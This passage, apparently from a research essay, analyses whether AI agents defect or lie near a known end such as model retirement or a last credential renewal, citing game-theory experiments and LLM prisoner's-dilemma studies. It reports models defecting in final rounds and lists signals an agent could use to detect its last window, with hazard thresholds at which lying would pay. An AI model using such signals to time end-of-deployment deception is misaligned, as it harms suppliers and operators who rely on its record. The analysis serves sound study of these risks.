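For example, suppose that on 30 June the agent and its suppliers only have to close open orders, and neither side can gain by cheating. They can use a fast shared system or a slow exchange of signed documents, and each side does best by using whichever the other uses. Suppose also that the fast system is worth 12 more to the agent. Suppliers could then reserve it for an agent with a clean record. If they would discover a lie told on 29 June 90% of the time, the agent would lose an expected 0.9 × 0.99 × 12, or 10.69, by lying, which is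 more than the 10 it would gain.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe any repeated game as a long stretch of play followed by an "end-game". In their account, whether the end-game holds a large enough threat matters much more than whether the game is finite or infinite. The threat can be small compared with everything at stake earlier, because it only has to prevent unravelling in the final rounds, and earlier rounds can supply their own threats. The fixed renewal rule works similarly, since an agent's earlier conduct determines whether it reaches 30 June with a credential worth 11 or with none.

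Cooperation can also survive a known end among players who settle for a result close to the best available, because one of them may pass up a small gain in the last round.

### What people do when they know the end is coming

Laboratory experiments with people support the prediction about the last round much more strongly than the prediction about the first. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld each play 25 ten-round games, changing opponents after each game. The students sat in separate rooms. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs a round, and mutual defection paid 10. A player who defected against a cooperator gained 145, and the cooperator lost 50.

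The students took several games to learn to cooperate, and only then discovered the advantage of defecting near the end. In 96% of the last five games, both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds, and once one defected, both did so until the end. The round in which they planned to defect also moved earlier, from an average of 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. Group averages in the final game ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. Selten and Stoecker could not tell whether cooperation would eventually disappear or settle at a stable level.

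Some later experiments seemed to conflict with theirs, because players waited longer to defect as they gained experience. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with New York University undergraduates. Each student played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Players always earned 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected, but the researchers varied the points for rounds in which only one player defected. In the "easy" version, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. In the "difficult" version, the defector earned 87 and the cooperator 5.

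They also calculated how confident a player had to be that a partner would cooperate before it was worth starting with cooperation. In the easy game with eight rounds, a player who cooperates until betrayed earns 408 points with a partner who does the same, while a player who always defects earns 336 from that partner. Against a partner who always defects, the first player earns 295 and the second earns 312. Starting with cooperation is therefore better if the chance of a cooperative partner is above 19%. The table compares this threshold with how often students cooperated in their first 15 games and in later ones.

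| Game | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, early to late games | Last-round cooperation, early to late games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 79.7% to 88.2% | 9.0% to 3.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49.0% to 45.2% | 10.4% to 3.8% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49.3% to 57.1% | 7.9% to 4.0% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29.1% to 19.5% | 4.1% to 3.2% |

Almost nobody cooperated in the last round of any version, and cooperation there became even rarer with experience. First-round cooperation varied widely, but the two games with the same 41% threshold had similar rates, although one was twice as long. This suggests that longer games encourage cooperation because there is more to gain from it, rather than because people struggle to reason back through more rounds.

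Embrey and colleagues explain the conflicting results by separating two things that players learn. Beginners often defect early and then try to restore cooperation. With practice they switch to a simpler plan of cooperating until a chosen round, or until their partner defects, and defecting from then on. This makes them more cooperative in the early rounds. But they also gradually learn to defect earlier, because the best reply to someone who plans to defect in round 8 is to defect in round 7. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

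The researchers then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation remained in the early rounds after 1,000 games, but it was still declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) had found a similar pattern in evolutionary simulations, where partial cooperation could last for long periods before defection eventually eliminated it.

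Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested whether people cooperate because they are unsure about the other player, and found that this explanation predicted behaviour well. Embrey and colleagues also found support for it, but removing the most cooperative people from their simulations sped up unravelling only a little, and the payoffs mattered more.

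People also seem to anticipate the end. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. Their answers were generally accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

The students began defecting earlier only after going through many endings, each with a new partner. A purchasing agent goes through its model's retirement once, so it may have no comparable chance to learn, unless its training has already taught it something similar. Its suppliers are closer to the students' position because they go through an ending every time a customer replaces a model. If last-day promises keep proving false, suppliers may withdraw a little earlier with each retirement.

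## How an agent can tell that its current credential is the last

So far, the purchasing agent has known that 30 June is its last day. An agent that has not read the date anywhere has to estimate it, and the base example shows how sure it would need to be before the estimate changed its behaviour. With a long future ahead, the agent gains 10 from a false promise and expects to lose 89.1. It can lose only a renewal that was going to come, so if h is its retirement hazard, the expected loss falls to (1 − h) × 89.1. The gain from lying exceeds this loss once h is above about 89%. If the lie gained the agent 50 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 44%.

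These thresholds assume that a renewal would bring the usual long future. An agent might raise its estimate that the current credential is the last because of, roughly from strongest to weakest signal, an announced retirement date, a cap on renewals, a replacement credential that fails to arrive, the release of a successor, or a fall in traffic. Only the first two can let the agent identify the last window in advance.

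### An announced retirement date

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It posts the date on that public page and emails customers who use the model through its own API. Every dated notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days.

With 60 days' notice, an agent learns of the end about 60 windows ahead if its credentials last 24 hours, and 1,440 windows ahead if they last one hour. A calculating agent needs far less warning. In the worked example with 90% detection, it would lie only in the last two daily windows, so it could wait until the morning of 29 June to read the notice and lose nothing. The early notice matters more to suppliers, who can read it too and start to discount the agent's promises weeks before the end.

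OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get much less, such as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it. Its table of upcoming shutdowns also includes shorter notice than the general rule suggests. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027.

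Google's practice varies more. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, reports that Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its general models and promises at least two weeks' notice for previews. Google's (2026) Gemini API changelog includes cases with less notice. On 8 October 2026, Google announced there that Gemini 3.7 Flash was deprecated and that it was already sending that model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

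| Type of model | Stated minimum notice | Recent case | Daily windows between notice and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5, 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | GPT-5, 11 June to 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| OpenAI, image models | 3 months | GPT-Image-2, 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 | 92 |
| Google, previews | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 26 February to 9 March 2026 | 11 |
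| Google, general models | An earliest date | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 8 October 2026 | 0 |

Software can read some of these dates directly. OpenAI's API has an endpoint that lists its models, and each entry can include a `shutdown_date` field. OpenAI recommends it for monitoring shutdowns automatically. Google's *Class ModelStatus*, part of the reference for its Java software kit, describes a similar optional field, `retirementTime`. An agent's software could check such a field every morning and count the renewals left.

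A published date can still be slightly wrong. In October 2025, one Anthropic page gave the retirement date of the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models as 29 October in one table and 22 October in another. The page now gives 28 October, so an agent that relied on the 22 October date would have expected its last window six days too soon. Kim reports that Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June in early March 2026, although Google's changelog already has the later date in an entry for 18 February. A developer can also announce a deprecation without a retirement date. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026, and in December its retirement date was still "To be announced".

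The retirement date also depends on where the model runs. Anthropic's dates cover the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. An agent that read the developer's public page could therefore expect to be retired on the published date even though its operator had arranged to keep the model running longer.

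An operator may also switch models early, which would put the last window before the published date. Kim's study suggests that this is unusual. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Two people then checked a sample of 300, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. An estimated 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, and 89% of those from Anthropic's models did. Popular projects did not migrate earlier than obscure ones.

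Some of those late changes were probably to applications that nobody was using. Of the genuine migrations after shutdown in the checked sample, the coders classed 40% as repairs to working systems and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure. Even so, the developer's date is usually a good guide to when an old model is last used, because few operators stop using it much earlier.

The shutdown date is a less precise guide to when operators will migrate if they have longer notice. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only about 13% of migrations came after the shutdown. Across the retirements from OpenAI and Anthropic, a notice period about 2.7 times as long cut the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. The Assistants API was a tool for building applications, not a model, and leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan.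 But if the pattern holds for models, an agent with a year's warning would know less precisely when its operator would stop using it than one with 60 days' warning.

### How well the earliest date predicts the end

Anthropic lists a "Not sooner than" retirement date for each active model before it announces that model's retirement. The table compares the dates on its October 2025 page with what had happened by early December 2026.

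| Claude model | Earliest date, as listed in October 2025 | Notice given | Actual retirement | Days after earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 May 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 32 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 62 |
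| Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 120 |
| Haiku 3 | 7 March 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 409 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2026 | None yet | Still active | At least 49 |

Anthropic kept every one of these promises, retiring no model before its earliest date. The date is much less reliable as a forecast of when a model will retire. Of the seven retired models, two ended on their earliest date, two ended about a month later, and Haiku 3 lasted over a year longer. The smaller, cheaper Haiku models have lasted longest past their dates, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

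An agent that knew only the earliest date would therefore have little reason to treat that day as its last, because two out of seven is 29%, well below either threshold in the example. The agent could do better by also using the 60-day rule. If 15 October arrives and Anthropic has not published a notice, the agent can conclude that it has at least 60 more days. Haiku 4.5 had no notice in early December, so it should run until at least early February 2027. A missing notice is good evidence that the current window is not the last, and it gives a calculating agent a reason to keep behaving.

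An agent that knew its own identifier and today's date could roughly estimate its earliest retirement date without seeing the page. For seven of the eight models in the table, the identifier ends in a date exactly one year before the earliest retirement date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-20250514`. The exception is Haiku 4.5, whose earliest retirement date is two weeks later than this pattern implies. Anthropic also tells users that it has historically deprecated most models around a year after release. Newer identifiers, such as `claude-opus-5-5`, contain no date.

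### A cap on the number of renewals

Some credential systems limit how many times an agent can renew. *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, proposes a broker that issues each agent a token for a single task. The token lasts five minutes by default. An agent with a longer task can renew it, but renewal can never widen its permissions. The broker logs every renewal, and a maximum renewal limit prevents indefinite extension. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026), the fuller specification, adds a hard ceiling to the limit and gives the default lifetime as five to ten minutes.

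An agent that knows its renewal limit can tell exactly which token is its last by counting renewals. If a five-minute token can be renewed 12 times, the agent receives 13 tokens in all, so the 13th is its last. Its access lasts 65 minutes if it renews each token just before expiry, but only 35 minutes if it renews each one halfway through, because each renewal then adds only two and a half minutes.

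The cap creates a last window in every long task, even when the model has years left before retirement. In Artis's design, each run of an agent also gets a new identity that the system never reuses. A clean record in one run doesn't benefit the next unless the operator connects them through the logs. For a model that cares only about the current run, the continuation value is whatever it can still do before the limit, which falls to zero at the end of each task.

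Artis uses the cap to limit how long any one grant of access can last, and it does that well. But an end that would otherwise come once a year can now come many times a day. Each one does less damage, because an agent can misuse a token for one task less than the purchasing agent could misuse its general permission to order and pay.

A known cap is a weaker signal of retirement than an announced date because the operator can start the same model again under a new identity. The task may also finish before the cap is reached. If the cap is visible only to the broker, the agent learns of it when the broker refuses a renewal, though its current token may still work at that point.

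### A replacement credential that does not arrive

Identity systems often replace a credential well before it expires, so a brief fault doesn't lock the workload out. An agent that usually receives replacements early could notice when one does not arrive. How much time it then has to act, if any, depends on how long the old credential remains valid.

The purchasing agent would have no time to act between learning that its credential was the last and losing access, because each new credential arrives just as the previous one expires. If no new credential arrives at nine in the morning, the agent has already lost its access.

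A company that used SPIRE would have a different schedule. SPIRE is widely used software for issuing credentials to workloads under a set of open standards called SPIFFE. By default, SPIRE replaces a credential halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. (The "SPIRE Agent" in the title is a program that fetches credentials, not an AI agent.) A 24-hour credential issued at nine in the morning would be replaced at nine in the evening. If the company had decided to issue no more, the agent could infer this when no replacement arrived, and it would still have 12 hours of access.

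If a credential lasts for a time L and the system normally replaces it after a fraction f of that time, a missed replacement gives the agent at most (1 − f) × L of warning before the credential expires. Shorter credentials give proportionally less warning. When f is one half, a one-hour credential gives at most 30 minutes.

Operators can change the fraction for certificates, though not for some of SPIRE's tokens. The `availability_target` setting makes SPIRE replace a certificate a chosen time before it expires, so that workloads can survive a longer server failure. The target must be at least 24 hours, and at least 12 hours must pass between issue and replacement. If the certificate's lifetime is too short for that, SPIRE uses the halfway rule.

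| Certificate lifetime | Availability target | Normal replacement after | Longest warning from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | None | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | None | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 36 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | None | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 7 days | 24 hours | 6 days | 24 hours |

The 36-hour certificate shows that a generous target can raise the warning above half a window. The same setting shortens the warning for a seven-day certificate because the system waits longer before replacing it.

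A fault can also keep a replacement credential from arriving. The identity server may be down, for example, in which case SPIRE keeps retrying, by default at intervals that grow to about four minutes. Suppose one expected replacement in 500 never comes because the operator has stopped renewing, and a fault delays one in 100 of the rest by more than an hour. If an hour passes without a replacement, the chance that the operator has stopped is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01), or 17%. If faults delay only one in 2,000 by more than six hours, the chance after six hours is 80%.

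An 80% hazard is still below the 89% at which the agent would lie for a gain of 10, but well above the 44% at which it would lie for a gain of 50. As the hours pass, the agent becomes surer that its access is ending but has less access left to misuse. It would become sure sooner in a well-run system where faults are rare and brief, because a missing renewal would be less likely to be due to a fault.

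The larger weakness of this signal is that renewal may continue when a model is retired, since the company may keep the agent's identifier for the successor. In that case, a SPIRE system would deliver the next credential on schedule on the evening of 30 June. The old model would use it until nine the next morning, when the new model would take it over with 12 hours left before it expires.

Renewal would also continue normally if the operator had missed the retirement notice. Kim found several cases in which developers learned of a retirement only when requests began to fail. Email notices can be missed because they go to the account that created the access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left. An agent that read the public page could then know about its last window when the operator didn't.

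### The release of a successor

On Google's Vertex AI platform, the release of a new stable model is an official sign that the old one will be retired. Google Cloud announces the old model's retirement date once the new version is public, then blocks new access to the old model one month before that date.

Google has sometimes retired a Gemini API model soon after releasing its replacement. It released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026 and redirected requests for 3.7 Flash to it 36 days later. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only 56 days. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's announcements, lists a similar case. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, deprecated Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December, and was to redirect Argon requests to Carbon from 15 December.

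Google does not retire its models in a fixed order. When it redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash, it kept the older 3.6 Flash and recommended that model as the replacement for 3.5 Flash. At Anthropic, a successor's release is a poor guide to when a model will retire. Claude Opus 4.6 was still active in December 2026, when Anthropic's model list also included Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. Haiku 3.5 retired two months before its predecessor, Haiku 3.

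The release of a successor also leaves the retirement date unknown. Suppose an agent knows after the release that it will be retired within 40 days, with each day equally likely. Its hazard, the chance of being retired that day if it is still running, is 2.5% on the first day and 5% after 20 days. The release shortens the agent's expected future, which lowers its continuation value, but the agent still can't identify the last window until it has almost reached it.

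### Falling traffic

If customers moved to new models before the old ones closed, an agent might notice that it had less work. Kim's figures suggest that this drop is often small, since most migrations come after the shutdown. Fixes rose 25-fold in the week after some of Anthropic's short-notice retirements, as would be expected if many applications had run until they broke. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, migrations stayed between about 23 and 29 a week from February through July 2026, with no jump when the model closed on 1 June.

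These figures count code changes rather than requests, so traffic could still have fallen. Large customers might move most of their requests early while many small ones stayed. But even then, an agent sees only its own work. If the purchasing agent places fewer orders in June, the company may be testing a successor on part of the work, or the warehouse may be full.

Restrictions on new customers are just as ambiguous. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before and said that the models were not deprecated. On 2 November, according to Releasebot, it deprecated two of them and gave 29 days' notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was under the same restriction, remained available.

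### What the model can see

All these signals reach some part of the system, but not necessarily the model that makes the decisions. The rule from Kasselman and colleagues that keeps credentials away from the language model also prevents the model from reading a credential's expiry time or detecting that a replacement is late. The surrounding software handles renewal, and the model receives information about a problem only if that software passes it on.

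In their description, the software gives the model a context that may include instructions, user requests, descriptions of tools, and the results of earlier actions. The rule on credentials does not keep a retirement date out of that context. A purchasing agent that can browse the web could find the date on the developer's page, an agent that reads company email could find it in the notice, and one that runs programs could see it in a warning. In a forum thread titled *Which models should we switch to since current model gives message*, a user quotes a message with the exact date on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reach "end-of-life".

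Coding agents may come across such dates during their normal work. OpenAI suggests that customers ask Codex, its coding agent, to move their projects to a recommended replacement. In Kim's data, 43% of the matched code changes listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. Kim also recommends that developers put deprecation warnings in API responses and software logs, because those would reach the running system when an email might not. Such warnings would help operators avoid failures, but they would also let more agents read the date.

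A model is unlikely to know its own retirement date from training, because developers finish training a model before they release it, and Anthropic's recent retirement notices came about a year or more after release. At most, the model could have learned the general pattern, such as how long earlier models lasted and how much notice the developer gives. Anthropic has committed to interviewing models when it deprecates them, but what a model learns in an interview would not automatically reach the copies working for customers.

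Many agents also start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Such an agent can't compare this week's orders with last month's or count how many times the system has renewed its credential. If it read the retirement notice in May and the operator kept no record of that session, it would have to find the notice again on 30 June. It would also need to know the current date and which model it was running on. An agent with a persistent memory file needs to find the notice only once, because it can write down the date and read it in later sessions.

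## How people and AI models behave when they know the end is near

An agent that has worked out which credential is its last may still behave as before. The students in the laboratory games rarely did so in a round they knew was the last. The evidence on people outside the laboratory is more mixed. Language models range from not changing their behavior at all near the end to defecting every time it arrives.

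### People whose position is about to end

Like the purchasing agent, sellers on an auction site have a record that strangers use to decide whether to trust them. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), by the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, examines the feedback histories of a panel of eBay sellers. Sellers' weekly sales were growing by 5% before their first negative comment and shrinking by 8% after it. Just before they left the site, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average.

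Sellers who have decided to leave may stop making an effort because bad feedback can no longer reduce their sales. But Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, so some may have given up because of the complaints.

Term limits allow a cleaner comparison, because the law sets the end date and the office-holder can't move it. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, and the federal government audits how municipalities chosen by lottery spend federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the audit reports on nearly 500 municipalities and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors who could not.

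Mayors who have won two elections may differ from those who have won one in ways unrelated to their incentives. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. They still found more corruption among the second-term mayors, although the first-term mayors also stole. The gap was wider where courts were less likely to punish corruption, presumably because a mayor who fears prosecution has something to lose even without another election.

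Workers sometimes perform better once they know their factory will close. *Workers' Last Performance* (Bergman and Wigblad, 1999) describes Swedish factories that achieved their best results after management announced their closure. One explanation is that managers loosen their control before the closure, so workers have more freedom to organise the job themselves. These are case studies, and researchers are less likely to study a factory where everyone slacked off. The workers also had future careers to consider.

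The temptation differed in each case. A departing seller can keep the money for a poor item, and a mayor can divert public funds, but a machine operator gains little from bad work except an easier day. Removing a deterrent should matter most where the temptation was already strong, so the size of the payments the purchasing agent can approve on 30 June matters at least as much as the date.

### Ten-round games with 25 models

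*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest test of language models near a known end, covering 25 models from seven developers. The round-by-round results come from 7,668 plays of ten-round games in which a player can gain at others' expense, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the other with nothing. The prompt gave the rules, the full history, the total number of rounds and the current round number. Neutral letters stood for the two choices, so the model did not have to pick an option called "defect".

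| Model | Cooperation, all rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9% | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
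| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much as the theory predicts a calculating agent would. In its 61 games, it cooperated 33 times in round nine and never in round ten. Its opponents were fixed programs, and the best plan against one that plays tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. This earns 32 points, while defecting from round nine onwards earns 30, because the opponent retaliates in round ten. The misconduct stays in the last round for the same reason that it stays near 30 June under a fixed renewal rule. Affonso also found that, in their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often used words such as "trust" and "reputation" through round nine and switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round ten.

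Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 (56.9%) in round ten. These rates mostly reflect its opponents, some of which defect whatever happens. The model cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after one had defected. The change between rounds nine and ten is more useful than the level for predicting behavior in the last window, and Opus 4.6 hardly changed.

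Affonso suggests that Opus may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, since it cites fairness and mutual benefit in its explanations even in the last round. Or the model may not apply backward induction to this kind of choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference matters to an operator because a model that is strongly averse to breaking its word should keep it on 30 June even after someone points out that no renewal will follow, while a model that merely failed to work this out might not.

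GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate also barely changed in the last round, because it cooperated in fewer than 3% of games in every round. An operator who looked only for a drop at the end would group it with Opus 4.6.

These results are less precise than the decimals suggest. The most capable models played only against fixed programs and faced each one once in each game, for a total of 56 to 90 matches per model. The pooled rates also include games such as the El Farol bar, where players are better off going out only if fewer than 60% of players do the same. In that game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, defection is not clearly the best last move.

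### Changes from one model generation to the next

Based on Affonso's comparisons, a company that has retired one model without trouble has little reason to expect the same of the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation over all rounds fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3.

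Neither company's trend reliably predicts how its next model will behave. OpenAI's cooperation rate rose from 23.0% for GPT-5.3 to 48.4% for GPT-5.4, while Google's fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso also reports a 33-fold decline at OpenAI, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The decline between the two Mini models is about eightfold.

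Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost equally often over the whole game, at 69.0% and 70.9%, but differed widely in the tenth and final round. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in that round in 28 of 87 games (32%), and Sonnet 4.6 in 53 of 90 (59%). An operator who compared only their overall rates would have missed this difference.

### Twenty rounds with newer reasoning models

A later experiment found an even sharper split. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Half the partners were generous. They always rewarded cooperation and were more lenient than the rest when the model defected. The others cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating and took advantage of it in between. The researchers also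 told each model whether its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation, and showed it a face reacting to each result.

In the last round with a generous partner, Claude cooperated every time and GPT-5.2 defected every time, over 90 games each. By defecting, GPT-5.2 earned 7 points instead of 5, at the expense of a partner that had treated it well for 19 rounds. Gemini 3 always cooperated with a partner that had a good reputation. When the reputation was bad, it cooperated more if the partner's face had looked cooperative. All three generally defected against the exploitative partners.

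Over the whole game, Claude cooperated 56.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2's conduct before the last round therefore gave little warning of what it would do in that round. This is the most worrying result for an operator that relies on a clean record, because such a model would have a clean record up to 29 June.

The Gemini results conflict with the earlier ones. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round of any game, whereas de Melo and colleagues found that Gemini 3 always cooperated at the end with a generous partner of good reputation. The payoffs, cover story and opponents all differed, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. A model's last-round behaviour evidently depends on the situation as well as the model, so a test in one setting may mislead an operator about how the model will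 behave in another.

De Melo and colleagues ran the same design on three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Their choices in the last round mostly followed the same pattern as in earlier rounds, perhaps because they understood the game poorly. In a separate test where cooperating was the best choice whatever the partner did, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always did. A better understanding of the incentives may have allowed GPT-5.2 to exploit the last round, though it did not lead every newer model to do so. The comparison is flawed because the newer models had to explain every decision, which can itself change a model's choices, and the older ones, in the main runs, did not.

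A model that cooperates through the last round can also be exploited, because a partner that knows this can safely cheat it in that round. On 30 June, a supplier that knew which model the purchasing agent ran could send poor goods and expect no retaliation from the agent, although the company could still complain the next day.

### When a last-round lapse is not a calculation

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the newest models in any of these experiments, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 in a group game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of it with a probability they know in advance. A player who pays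 2 units every round contributes an equal share of the target.

Qwen3-235B contributed its share round after round, but in round ten almost every copy contributed nothing. All-Qwen groups reached the target in 2% of games. Every group would have reached it if its members had repeated their round-nine move.

A player maximizing its expected payoff would often have paid in the last round, although Qwen's behavior resembles the defection that theory predicts. Huynh and colleagues also placed Qwen with five scripted partners that always paid 2 units, and it still stopped in the last round, which left the pool one payment short. When a shortfall carries a 90% chance of losing everything, paying guarantees Qwen 20 units, while skipping gives it a 10% chance of keeping 22, or 2.2 on average. In games among its own copies, Qwen skipped as often when the group needed its payment as when it did not,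 so it seems to have responded to the round number and ignored the consequences. How often it skipped also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

The other models showed fewer signs of exploiting the end. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid an equal share in every round. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly skipped its last payment when the group could manage without it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped paying after the pool had reached its target, so neither habit does much harm.

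One unreliable member could still ruin the result for everyone. Groups of six Gemini models never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini models and one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 coped with the same partner because they had paid in more than they needed to. A company could apply this to the purchasing agent by scheduling any delivery or payment that others depend on before the last day. This would help whether the agent cheats or merely stops doing its work.

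### When the end is uncertain or hidden

An agent that has not read its retirement notice faces some chance of ending at any time, rather than a known end date. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested a similar situation by telling models the probability that a prisoner's dilemma would end after each round. The probability was 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and ten classic strategies. With the payoffs used, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is worthwhile if the chance of ending is at most 50%, so a calculating player should cooperate at 10% and 25% and defect at 75%.

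Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 decisions with written reasons, and found that the models performed differently as the probability of the game ending changed, and often referred to it. Google's models adapted most and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this lost them many points. The reasoning was not always sound. In one game, a Gemini model gave a 25% chance of ending as a reason to take points in the short term, but a chance that low does not justify defection by itself. Its opponent had also defected in two of the first three rounds, which is a better reason. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others of that period or earlier, and no game had a known last round.

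*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared games with a fixed end to games with an uncertain one. Six models played games of one, two or four rounds, or games of the same average length in which chance decided after each round whether to continue.

| Average length | Cooperation, fixed end | Cooperation, chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 16.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 rounds | 21.4% | 38.4% |
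| 4 rounds | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The top row makes it doubtful that the models cooperated more because they might meet the same partner again, though the lower two rows suggest this. A game that continues with probability zero is a one-round game, so the two versions in that row offered the same prospects, and the people in the original experiment treated them almost identically. The models, however, cooperated twice as often when the rules merely mentioned continuation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5% to 100%. Raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75% had no clear effect.

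If models treat renewal the same way, the words an operator uses about it could affect them more than the actual chance of renewal. But the experiment may be better evidence of how models play a part than of how they act for themselves, because the prompt told them they were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated in fewer than one round in ten under either rule.

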